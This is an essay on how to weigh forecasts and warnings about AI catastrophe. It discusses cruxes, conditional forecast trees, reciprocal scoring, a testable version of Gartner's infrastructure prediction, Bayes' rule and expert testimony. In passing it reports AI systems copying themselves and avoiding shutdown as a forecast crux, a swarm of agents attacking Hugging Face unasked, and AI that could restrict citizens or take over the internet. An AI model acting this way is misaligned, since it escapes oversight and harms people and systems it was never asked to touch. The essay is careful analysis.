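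To measure a crux, each participant estimates how likely the event is, then how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened and if it didn't. The institute gives one example of a fairly informative crux for each side.

| Estimate | Concerned participant | Sceptical participant |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, as things stand | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux event happens | 20% | 20% |
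| Catastrophe if the event happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |

The event in the concerned participant's column would be good news, and the event in the sceptic's column would be bad news. In each column, the estimates with and without the event, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to the starting estimate. For the concerned participant, 20% of 6.2 plus 80% of 29.7 comes to 25, the starting estimate. Someone whose estimates failed this check would expect to change their mind in a particular direction, and should change it now.

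The institute compares each crux with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. If *p* is the starting estimate, *c* is the chance of the crux event, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the estimates with and without it, the share of the uncertainty that the crux should remove is

1 − [*c* × *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *c*) × *H*(*p*₀)] / *H*(*p*),

where *H*(*x*) = −*x* log *x* − (1 − *x*) log(1 − *x*). *H* measures uncertainty. It is highest when the probability is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. The concerned participant's crux removes about 5% of the uncertainty, and the sceptic's removes about 9%.

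The best crux the two groups shared was whether METR, or a similar organization, would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that for a typical pair of opponents, who were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer should narrow the gap by only 5%, to about 21.5 points.

The institute points out that if the answer to one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. Answering several cruxes together might remove more of it, but the answers are probably related, and nobody knows how a combination of results would change people's minds.

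Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were poor cruxes. Both groups already put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, so faster progress would confirm what they both expected. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers rethink their assumptions if AI can complete weeks-long software projects without help, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Those are sensible tests of how soon AGI might arrive, but they wouldn't show whether it would be dangerous.

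The disagreement was smaller over longer periods. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the groups differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics expected this in 2450 and the concerned group in 2045. A sceptic in this study could therefore be quite worried about AI and still think predictions of disaster this century are wrong.

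This disagreement rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement.

The study covered very few people, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, referred some of the concerned participants. The result is therefore good evidence that long discussion can fail to bring opponents together, but it doesn't show how AI experts in general would respond. It also suggests a useful question for any commentator: what would they expect to see by 2030 if they were wrong?

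### Conditional forecasts and question trees

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used such forecasts to look for early signs of danger from AI. They worked in five steps:

1. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, first asking for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.
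2. The interviewees named events, often with dates such as 2030 or 2050, that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate.
3. A team of writers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria.
4. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, which helped the researchers choose a shortlist.
5. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts answered a smaller selection.

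Joining several of these questions produces a tree. Each branch is a possible sequence of events, with a probability of extinction at the end.

One of the highest-rated questions was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives in some country by 2030. It would resolve as "yes" if, for example, AI froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or prevented at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A "yes" would multiply the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk by 13.4 on average and the experts' by 1.9. Applied to the groups' average estimates, these multipliers would raise the experts' from 16.8% to about 32% and the superforecasters' from 0.25% to about 3.4%, which is still far below the experts' original estimate.

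McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. They measured each question by the share of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction that it was expected to remove. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular questions. The best interview question was expected to remove 6.3% of the uncertainty, and the best popular question 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

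Unsurprisingly, questions written to reveal extinction risk did this better than questions written for general interest. The comparison is still useful because it shows how little we can learn about catastrophe from the most popular AI forecasts. One of them, on whether AI would pass as human in conversation in a version of the Turing test, removed only 0.27% of the uncertainty about extinction risk.

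The exact scores deserve little weight. They came from eight superforecasters, all of whom thought extinction was very unlikely and had taken part in the adversarial collaboration. One person's strong opinion could dominate an average, as happened with the question about AI restricting people's lives. The scores also depend on how the forecasters say they would react. When the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can check whether the forecasters change their minds.

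Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public try the same exercise with the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators. A commentator could answer these questions in an afternoon. Listeners would then know which events should raise or lower the commentator's estimate, and could object if the commentator later treated every event as confirmation.

A conditional forecast doesn't necessarily show cause and effect. Alexander's example is the question of whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win the next election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helped them win. Similarly, if AI catastrophe were more likely in a world with strict AI laws, that wouldn't show the laws were harmful, because governments might have passed them after a series of frightening accidents.

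This is no problem if people only want a warning sign. A falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it. But a policymaker deciding whether to pass a law needs to know what the law would do. One solution is to ask forecasters to assume that the law takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same. That isolates the law's effect, but the forecasts can't be scored, because nobody can observe the same country both with and without the law.

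AI systems could fill in much larger trees than people have time for, but they were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. According to Alexander, the institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can find the right answers by reloading a saved game, changing one thing and seeing what difference it makes. Success at a game would be only limited evidence about forecasting real politics.

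### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Organizers of a forecasting tournament can't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. The organizers recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster wins a larger prize the closer their answer is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to research the question carefully and get near the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

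The method can fail if forecasters expect each other to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Nobody would gain by being the only one to change their answer in any of these cases. But if everyone knows that one of the three always works hard, the others have to work hard too.

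Forecasters also have a reason to misreport their beliefs if they think the other team is mistaken. In a mathematical model of the method, a forecaster gives weight *α* to being right and weight *π* to winning the prize. The best answer is

(*α* × own estimate of the truth + *π* × expected average of the others) / (*α* + *π*).

Someone who believes the risk of AI catastrophe is 10% but expects the others to say 1% would answer 5.5% if the two weights were equal. A larger prize would move the answer closer to 1%. Karger and colleagues argue that this shouldn't happen among forecasters known to be accurate, since nobody would expect them to be biased. But superforecasters have badly underestimated AI progress, so a participant could reasonably expect the others to be biased on this subject.

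Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about outcomes such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York on 30 June 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed to be closest to the actual result. The second competed to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third had no incentive to be accurate.

| Group | Median error score (lower is better) |
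|---|---|
| Rewarded for matching the actual result | −0.53 |
| Rewarded for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 |

The first two groups were practically equal, although people rewarded for matching the actual result did slightly better on a second measure that used their full range of estimates. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to make careful short-term forecasts. But the questions were about quantities that had plenty of past data and that the superforecasters could predict well, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

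In summer 2020 Karger and colleagues tried the method on policies for reducing American deaths from COVID-19. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters ranked 13 policies or combinations of policies by how many lives they would save. The teams' rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters greatly underestimated total deaths. Their median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, while almost 379,000 people died in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

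The rankings could have been useful even though the totals were wrong, and later research supported some of them. For example, bans on large gatherings seem to have been among the less effective policies. But the forecasters considered a strict three-week stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, so agreement between the teams didn't guarantee that they were right. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

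The 2022 tournament used a different version of reciprocal scoring for questions that would resolve after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say. This removed the pressure to misreport their own views, but the prize didn't directly reward them for being accurate.

People who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among AI experts, the median was 0.24% for the top fifth, which contained only five people, and 3% for the whole group.

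The superforecasters' better scores may partly reflect how well they know each other. Hadshar notes that they did better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts. If familiarity did raise the scores, they are weaker evidence for the lower estimates than sceptics may think.

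Reciprocal scoring can't reveal an error that everyone shares. If the tournament had used it for the International Mathematical Olympiad question, a superforecaster who predicted the group's median of 2.3% would have scored perfectly and been badly wrong. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the gains from such methods may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. Reciprocal scoring is a reasonable way to motivate people to work on a question that can't be scored against the outcome, but a high score is weak evidence that someone's estimate of extinction risk is accurate.

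### Making Gartner's infrastructure prediction testable

Warnings about events that people would survive can be scored directly, without these substitutes, if they are worded carefully. Gartner's press release *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (February 2026) predicts that this will happen "by 2028". One of its examples is a model that misreads electricity demand and needlessly cuts power to whole regions. Gartner says the cause could be as simple as a flawed update or a misplaced decimal point.

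Gartner's prediction includes a type of event, a cause, a group of countries and a year, so it is more specific than most public warnings. But nobody could score it reliably as it stands. Gartner doesn't give a probability or say how long a shutdown must last, how many people it must affect, or who will decide the cause. "By 2028" could mean before 2028 begins or before it ends, and the later reading allows over 50% more time. Whether a country qualifies could also be disputed, since Spain, for example, belongs to the G20 only through the European Union.

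Gartner defines the systems involved broadly, including industrial controls, robots, drones and other technology that senses and acts on the physical world. The release mentions both manufacturing plants and power grids as key systems. So it is unclear whether the prediction would come true if a badly configured model stopped one factory for an afternoon, or only if one caused a national blackout.

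Here are three ways to write the resolution criteria.

| | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Any stoppage at a power, water, transport or manufacturing site | At least a million people lose power, water, phone service or trains for six hours | At least half of a country's people lose power for 24 hours |
| Test of cause | A news report blames AI | An official report finds that the outage would not have happened without a wrong setting, update or data entry in a machine learning system | As in the middle version |
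| Deadline | End of 2028 | End of 2028, with the official report due by the end of 2030 | End of 2027, with the official report due by the end of 2029 |
| Judge | Gartner | Three engineers with no ties to Gartner, named in advance | As in the middle version |
| Illustrative probability | Over 99% | About 11% | About 0.2% |

The probabilities depend on invented rates, because Gartner gives no figures for how often such failures occur. For the loose version, suppose that 10,000 sites in G20 countries use AI to control equipment, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of stopping because of a configuration error. There would be an average of ten stoppages a year, so at least one by the end of 2028 would be practically certain.

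For the middle version, suppose the G20 countries have 20 outages of the required size each year from all causes, and AI misconfiguration causes one in 500 of them. About 58 such outages would occur between the press release and the end of 2028, and the expected number caused by AI would be 0.115. The chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−0.115), or about 11%. For the strict version, if one enormous blackout occurs every two years and AI causes the same share, the chance is about 0.2%.

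The probability depends heavily on the share of outages due to AI. In the middle version, raising that share from one in 500 to one in 50 increases the probability from 11% to 68%, and lowering it to one in 5,000 reduces the probability to about 1%. Anyone who is confident that Gartner is right or wrong about an event of this size should be able to explain which of these shares is realistic.

The test of cause needs the most care. For example, an engineer might misplace a decimal point while updating an AI model during a heatwave that is already straining the grid. The model might then disconnect two cities, and an operator might make the outage longer by restarting equipment in the wrong order. Under the middle version, this event doesn't count if the heatwave or the operator would have caused a six-hour outage even with the correct number. An attack by hackers wouldn't count either, because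 Gartner's prediction is about mistakes.

An official inquiry can take more than a year, so the middle version separates the deadline for the outage from the deadline for the report. Without separate deadlines, a blackout in December 2028 would count as a miss only because the investigators hadn't finished. The judges would also need a rule for countries that keep their investigations secret. They could accept the operator's own report or record the question as unresolved.

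Gartner would then have to replace "will" with a probability. If it chose 90% for the middle version and no such outage occurred, its Brier score would be 0.81, compared with about 0.01 for someone who said 11%. If the outage did occur, Gartner would score 0.01 and the other forecaster 0.79. A critic who considers the prediction marketing could give a probability for the same question and be scored the same way.

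Forecasters could revise their estimates before 2028 ends by watching for earlier warning signs, such as smaller outages that regulators blame on AI settings, near misses in which operators had to override an AI system, and grid companies that let AI disconnect customers without human approval. Suppose a forecaster starts at 11% and sees a 30% chance that regulators will report at least three smaller outages due to AI by the end of 2027. If the forecaster would raise the estimate to 25% after such reports, they should lower it to 5% without them, because 30% of 25 plus 70% of 5 is 11.

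Gartner recommends that operators install a secure way to override AI, test changes on a detailed simulation and monitor systems so that they can quickly reverse mistakes. If operators follow this advice, the prediction may fail because they prevented the accident it warned about. Forecasters could therefore give one probability if most large grid operators have installed such overrides by the end of 2027 and another if they have not. As with other conditional forecasts, the difference between the two might not show the effect of the overrides, since the operators most worried about an accident might be the first to install them.

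Some participants in the 2022 tournament argued that people would keep AI away from critical systems because the risks were obvious, while others expected people to hand over control because AI would be so much more efficient. An official finding that an AI system had shut down part of a national grid without human approval would support the second view. Such a blackout would provide little evidence on the broader question of whether advanced AI might deliberately resist human control, since a badly configured demand model could cut off a city without having any goals.

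## How far a claim should move an estimate

Nobody may ever score a commentator's warning of AI catastrophe, but the warning is still evidence, and a listener can estimate how strong it is. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, a theorem about how far to change an estimate after learning something new. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 2%, for example, is odds of 1 to 49. The rule is

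new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. For a warning, we divide the chance that this person would give it if the danger were real by their false-alarm rate, which is the chance that they would give it if there were no danger.

### A frequent warner and a rare one

Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2%, close to the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament. Then a podcaster who discusses AI doom most weeks says a catastrophe is coming. The listener thinks the podcaster would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds go from 1 to 49 to 1.5 to 49, or about 3%.

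Now suppose the warning had come from an engineer who has protected power grids for decades and almost never speaks in public. The engineer would probably stay quiet even if the danger were real, so the listener puts the chance of a warning at 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.02 if it isn't. The ratio is 15, and the estimate rises to about 23%.

| Source | Warns if danger is real | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | From 2% to | From 12% to |
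|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcaster | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3% | 17% |
| Engineer | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 23% | 67% |

The last column uses a starting estimate of 12%, the AI experts' median in the same tournament. Two listeners who give a warning the same weight can still reach very different estimates if they start from different ones.

The engineer's warning is stronger evidence than the podcaster's only because the engineer would rarely give one without a real danger. The podcaster is three times as likely as the engineer to speak up about a real danger, so the podcaster's silence would be more informative. If the podcaster studied the subject and decided not to warn, the estimate should fall from 2% to about 0.5%, whereas the engineer's silence would lower it only to 1.4%.

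Incentives matter mainly because they change the false-alarm rate. Suppose someone offers the engineer a book contract, and the prospect of sales adds 0.2 to the chance of a warning whether or not the danger is real. The chance of a warning becomes 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.22 if it isn't. The engineer is now more likely to speak up about a real danger, but the likelihood ratio has dropped from 15 to 2.3, so the warning raises a 2% estimate only to 4.4%. The experiments on confidence and audiences suggest that such rewards are common, though they don't show how large the effect is for any particular person.

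These inputs are judgments. Nobody has measured how often grid engineers give false alarms about AI, and small differences in that rate change the estimate a lot. A false-alarm rate of 0.01 would raise the estimate to 38%, and a rate of 0.04 would raise it to 13%. Few listeners could tell those two engineers apart, so it is more honest to try several plausible rates and report the range of estimates. Past behaviour helps a little, since someone who also predicted disaster from earlier technologies that turned out fairly harmless has a high false-alarm rate.

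A warning about 2100 can only reflect what the speaker knows today, which also limits how far it should move an estimate. If the most alarming facts available to the engineer would multiply the odds by five, the engineer's warning can't justify multiplying them by more than five, however rare such warnings are. A ratio of 15 is therefore generous for a distant catastrophe, and would be easier to defend for a failure expected next month.

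The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. An investor who calls AI risk nonsense in every interview might do so with probability 0.9 if there were no danger and 0.6 if there were, so his claim would lower a 2% estimate to 1.3%. If a researcher who had worried about AI for years concluded that the danger had passed, the probabilities might be 0.3 if there were no danger and 0.02 if there were, and the estimate would fall from 2% to 0.14%. This shifts the odds by a factor of 15, as does the jump from 2% to 23%, though the change in percentage points is much smaller.

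### Blending a stated 90% with a 2% baseline

Many commentators give a number, which a listener may prefer to mix with their own estimate. Suppose the commentator says 90%, the listener's baseline is 2%, and the listener gives the commentator a weight of one tenth. Two common ways to combine them, averaging the probabilities and averaging the log-odds (the natural logarithms of the odds), give very different answers.

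| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 90% | 10.8% |
| Average the log-odds | 0.9 × ln(1/49) + 0.1 × ln(9) = −3.28, which is odds of about 1 to 27 | 3.6% |

Averaging probabilities makes sense if the listener believes that one of the two estimates is right and that there is a one-in-ten chance it is the commentator's. The 10.8% then follows from the ordinary rules of probability. But a one-in-ten chance that the risk really is 90% is a lot to grant someone with no track record, and a listener who chose the weight out of politeness may not have meant to grant it.

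Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both numbers are imperfect estimates based on partial evidence and the listener wants the same answer whether they blend the numbers before or after updating on news. Suppose regulators disclose an incident that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The baseline rises from 2% to 9.3%, and the commentator's figure rises from 90% to 97.8%. A listener who gives the commentator 10% of the weight and averages log-odds gets 15.8% in either order. One who averages probabilities with the same weights gets 38% by blending first and 18% by updating first.

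Averaging the two probabilities before updating on an incident gives a different answer from averaging them afterwards if the weights stay fixed. The commentator who said 90% expected such incidents more than the person who said 2%, so the commentator deserves more weight after one occurs. If the incident had a 50% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 10% chance in a safe one, the commentator's weight should rise from 10% to 32%, and both orders then give 38%. Averaging probabilities is therefore consistent only if the listener keeps revising the weights, which hardly anyone does.

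Both methods handle extreme claims badly. A claim of 100% has infinite log-odds, so blending it in at any weight above zero makes the result 100%, and a claim of 0% makes it 0%. Anyone using this method has to cap such claims first. Averaging probabilities can raise a low estimate much more than it can lower it. At a weight of one tenth, a claim of certain doom raises an estimate of 2% to 11.8%, but a claim of no danger lowers it only to 1.8%. Someone who started at 2% and gave a tenth of the weight to each claim would end up at 11.6%, nearly six times their original estimate.

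For unscored commentators, blending in log-odds seems the better default. It moves the estimate from 2% to 3.6%, which treats the claim as having a likelihood ratio of 1.8. That is much closer to the strength of the podcaster's warning as evidence than the ratio of about 6 implied by moving to 10.8%. The listener should use either a blend or a likelihood ratio, since using both would count the same statement twice.

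### Ten warnings that count as one

Suppose ten podcasters give the same warning, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to about 58, and the estimate rises from 2% to 54%. But commentators on AI read the same essays and interview each other. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then *n* sources are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

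independent ones. With ten sources and a correlation of 0.8, that is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. The estimate then rises to only about 3.2%, barely more than after one podcaster. Adding more podcasters hardly helps, because at that correlation even a million of them would count as 1.25.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy paper about how laypeople can choose between rival experts, used Bayes' rule to show when an extra voice adds nothing. Suppose one expert believes a claim and a second agrees. The likelihood ratio for the pair is the first expert's ratio multiplied by

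(chance the second agrees if the first is right) / (chance the second agrees if the first is wrong).

A devoted follower agrees with the first expert whether the expert is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who repeats only 40% of what the first expert believes, provided they are as likely to repeat the mistakes as the truths. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree had the first expert been wrong. That could be because they ran their own experiment, or tried hard to refute the first expert's reasons and couldn't.

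In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general, and that its failure affects how we should treat rumours. The objection is worth taking seriously partly because people choose whom to follow. If an editor prints 80% of the true stories that reach the newsroom and 60% of the false ones, each printed story has an extra likelihood ratio of 1.33, even if the editor investigated nothing. Goldman's formula allows for this, since such an editor is not repeating stories blindly, but it rules out counting ten reprints as ten investigations.

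### Separating the speaker from the argument

A warning usually comes with some reasoning and facts, and a listener who can check those needs to rely less on the speaker's reputation. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* goes further and argues that an expert's authority adds nothing once the listener fully understands the argument. On this view, an expert's opinion is useful as evidence that a good argument exists, because true claims tend to have good arguments behind them and good arguments tend to persuade experts. Someone who already understands the argument doesn't need that evidence.

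This seems right, but "fully" is a demanding condition. Yudkowsky conceded that in practice nobody can ignore authority altogether, because a good authority is more likely to know about evidence that would undermine the argument. A reader can follow every step of an essay on AI risk without knowing that a later experiment contradicted one of them. Goldman describes this difficulty by distinguishing exoteric statements, which a layperson can check, from esoteric ones, which only specialists can.

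In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow the pace of improvement. He based part of his case on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could have done catastrophic damage. Outside researchers have investigated the incident, so a reader can judge it without relying on Amodei. A reader who has already raised their estimate because of the incident shouldn't raise it again because Amodei finds it alarming.

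Amodei also writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. Much of the evidence is inside AI companies, so here readers do have to rely on the speaker. His access to it gives the claim more weight, but his stake in his company's success is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

For the parts that a layperson can't check, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about the experts themselves.

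| Goldman's evidence | What a listener could look for in AI risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How each expert argues | Whether one side answers objections that the other leaves standing | Skilled debaters can look better informed than they are |
| Agreement from other experts | People who reached the same view by a different route | Most have read and met each other |
| Credentials and ratings by other experts | Training in machine learning, security or forecasting | A qualification in one of these says little about the others |
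| Interests and biases | Income, investments, funding and professional loyalties | Nearly everyone in the debate has some |
| Track record | Past forecasts, all of them counted | Most commentators have none |

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence. In 2000, a layperson couldn't tell whether a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on a given day in 2130 was correct, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. Somebody who keeps getting such predictions right must know something others don't. Goldman adds that proven experts can then vouch for people they have trained or assessed. Nobody can build such a record by predicting human extinction, because nobody would be left to check a correct prediction.

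Credentials don't protect against bad reasoning either. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and had earlier argued that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. The earlier claim goes too far for forecasting, since Tetlock's experts easily beat his undergraduates.

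### Experts outside their own field

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) concludes that experts judge matters outside their field so often that people ought to be more modest. The chemist Linus Pauling, who promoted vitamin C as a remedy, is a familiar example. But many questions, which Ballantyne calls "hybridized", belong to more than one field. The essay *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which requires both engineering and climate science. An expert in only one of these fields knows more than a layperson but is still trespassing.

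Forecasting an AI catastrophe takes expertise from an unusual number of fields. For an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon, a machine learning researcher can judge what the models will be able to do, a biologist can judge how hard the remaining laboratory work is, and a terrorism scholar can judge how many people would try. If the researcher is 90% sure that models will be able to give the necessary help, but the other two specialists put their parts at 20% and 10%, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.8%. (The numbers are invented, and each later one assumes that the earlier steps have happened.) A listener can therefore accept everything the researcher says about AI and still reject the researcher's forecast of mass death. Hinton made this kind of mistake about radiologists, because he knew much more about deep learning than about hospitals.

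Ballantyne and Dunning argue in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that trespassers, people who judge questions outside their own field, will often have reason to either learn the other fields or avoid confident answers once they think about their position. Outsiders can still be worth hearing, because experts from several fields can together answer a question that spans them. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that people can be justified in judging questions outside their field more often than most philosophers have recognized, if they also know how and to whom to defer. Superforecasters are trespassers by design, and their results in politics and AI show that trespassing can go well or badly.

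Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises a harder objection. It reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay within their own fields, and asks who gets to define those fields. If only people who build large AI models count as experts on their dangers, nearly all the recognized experts will work for a handful of companies and share whatever blind spots those companies have. It is safer to ask which part of a claim a speaker is qualified to judge than whether the speaker is "an AI expert".

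### Is discounting for motive a fallacy?

Giving a warning less weight because its author sells books or insurance advice can look like an ad hominem fallacy, an attack on the person instead of the claim. It is one when listeners can check the argument themselves. A proof can be sound no matter who paid for it, and readers can check whether a consultancy's published figures add up regardless of its incentive to sell advice.

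When listeners can't check a warning themselves, the weight it deserves depends on who is giving it. Goldman argues that when two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person is less credible, and that interests can also distort sincere opinions. He cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. Even so, a reader who knows who funded a study has good reason to take that into account.

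Bayes' rule also limits how far a listener should discount a warning. If someone would give the warning whether or not there was any danger, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the listener's estimate stays at 2%. A motive to exaggerate can't push the estimate below that, because a lack of good testimony for a danger is not evidence of safety. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that AI is safe because the people warning about it profit from fear, or that it must be dangerous because investors who stand to gain have called it safe.

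A better version of the objection is that motives are easy to find. Safety researchers need grants, companies want customers and sceptics want readers, so a listener can use motive to dismiss whoever they already dislike. Goldman raises the related problem that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, which outsiders would struggle to detect. The remedy is to estimate false-alarm rates for both sides before deciding whom to believe, and to discount claims equally when the speakers have equal stakes.

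### The October 2026 report from AI company insiders

In October 2026 a news story spread that insiders at AI companies expected a major disaster within twelve months. The original article was more guarded. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios on 9 October, Curi (2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. They had in mind an event, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. Near the end, Curi wrote that "many" industry insiders believed "a major event" would occur in the next six to twelve months. Elsewhere she wrote, without giving a timeframe, that many top researchers and executives believed a major incident was inevitable.

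The claim grew stronger as other outlets repeated it. Within hours, The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (2026) merged the two statements into a claim that an incident was "inevitable within the next 6 to 12 months". Tech Times UK's *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* (2026) changed the "event" to a "disaster" in its headline, although its text included a caution that the timeline was not a verified forecast. Life.ru's headline, *Осталось не более года* (2026), means "No more than a year left". Four days after the original, Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Giants Prepare for a “Catastrophic AI Event”*, described a catastrophe that some executives "consider inevitable". A reader who saw all five articles might have thought there were many separate warnings, but the articles shared one source for the timing.

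Even that source may not be independent of an earlier one. About four weeks before, Amodei had written that he worried a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet in "6–12 months", possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The insiders may have been repeating a figure that people across the industry had just read, or they and Amodei may have been looking at the same internal evidence. Amodei's statement was also weaker, because it was about what a swarm could be capable of, not what would happen. Curi's passage about inevitability links to an Axios article, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), in which security specialists argue about Amodei's warning. The article doesn't report that anybody considers a major incident inevitable.

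**Access.** The best reason to listen to insiders is that they have seen models the public hasn't. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) makes this argument and says its reporters talked with dozens of people at the companies for months and found them increasingly worried. Access should make people better at judging what the next models will be able to do. It helps much less in judging whether criminals will use those models for a huge attack, or whether banks and power companies will cope. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) describes a typical Anthropic employee as watching AI all day, then spending evenings and weekends discussing it with people who are equally absorbed. Such colleagues probably make many of the same errors, so agreement among ten of them may be little more evidence than the opinion of one.

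**Interest.** The insiders have reasons both to exaggerate the risk and to play it down. Curi reports that the companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. That lobbying becomes more urgent if people expect a disaster soon. Critics quoted by Axios in September accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using such warnings to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours large incumbents. But a disaster would also turn the public against these companies, and telling a journalist that one is coming is unlikely to reassure customers. These motives justify discounting the report somewhat, but not ignoring it.

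Unnamed insiders can speak without risking their jobs, and they don't gain fame, one of the usual rewards for a dramatic forecast. But they also lose nothing by being wrong, and nobody outside Axios knows whether they test models or work in sales. "Many" could mean eight people or eighty, and Curi doesn't say how many she asked or how many disagreed. A reporter could probably find eight worried people at companies this size in any month.

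Other employees have given their names. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of that at over 10% within ten years. Coxon gave up his job, which makes a false alarm less likely, though his warning also brought him a great deal of attention. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. All of this confirms that concern inside the companies is real and widespread, but it doesn't confirm the forecast of a major event within a year, because the letter asked for a policy and the September warnings were about extinction. Signing a shared letter also isn't the same as making a separate assessment.

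The forecast has a near deadline, but it is hard to check because "major event" is undefined. Curi describes a hacker who used AI tools to steal data on tens of thousands of customers of South Korean financial firms. If that counts as major, something similar within a year was close to certain, but an event that cut off a city's water was far less likely. OpenAI told Axios that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and "are not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment.

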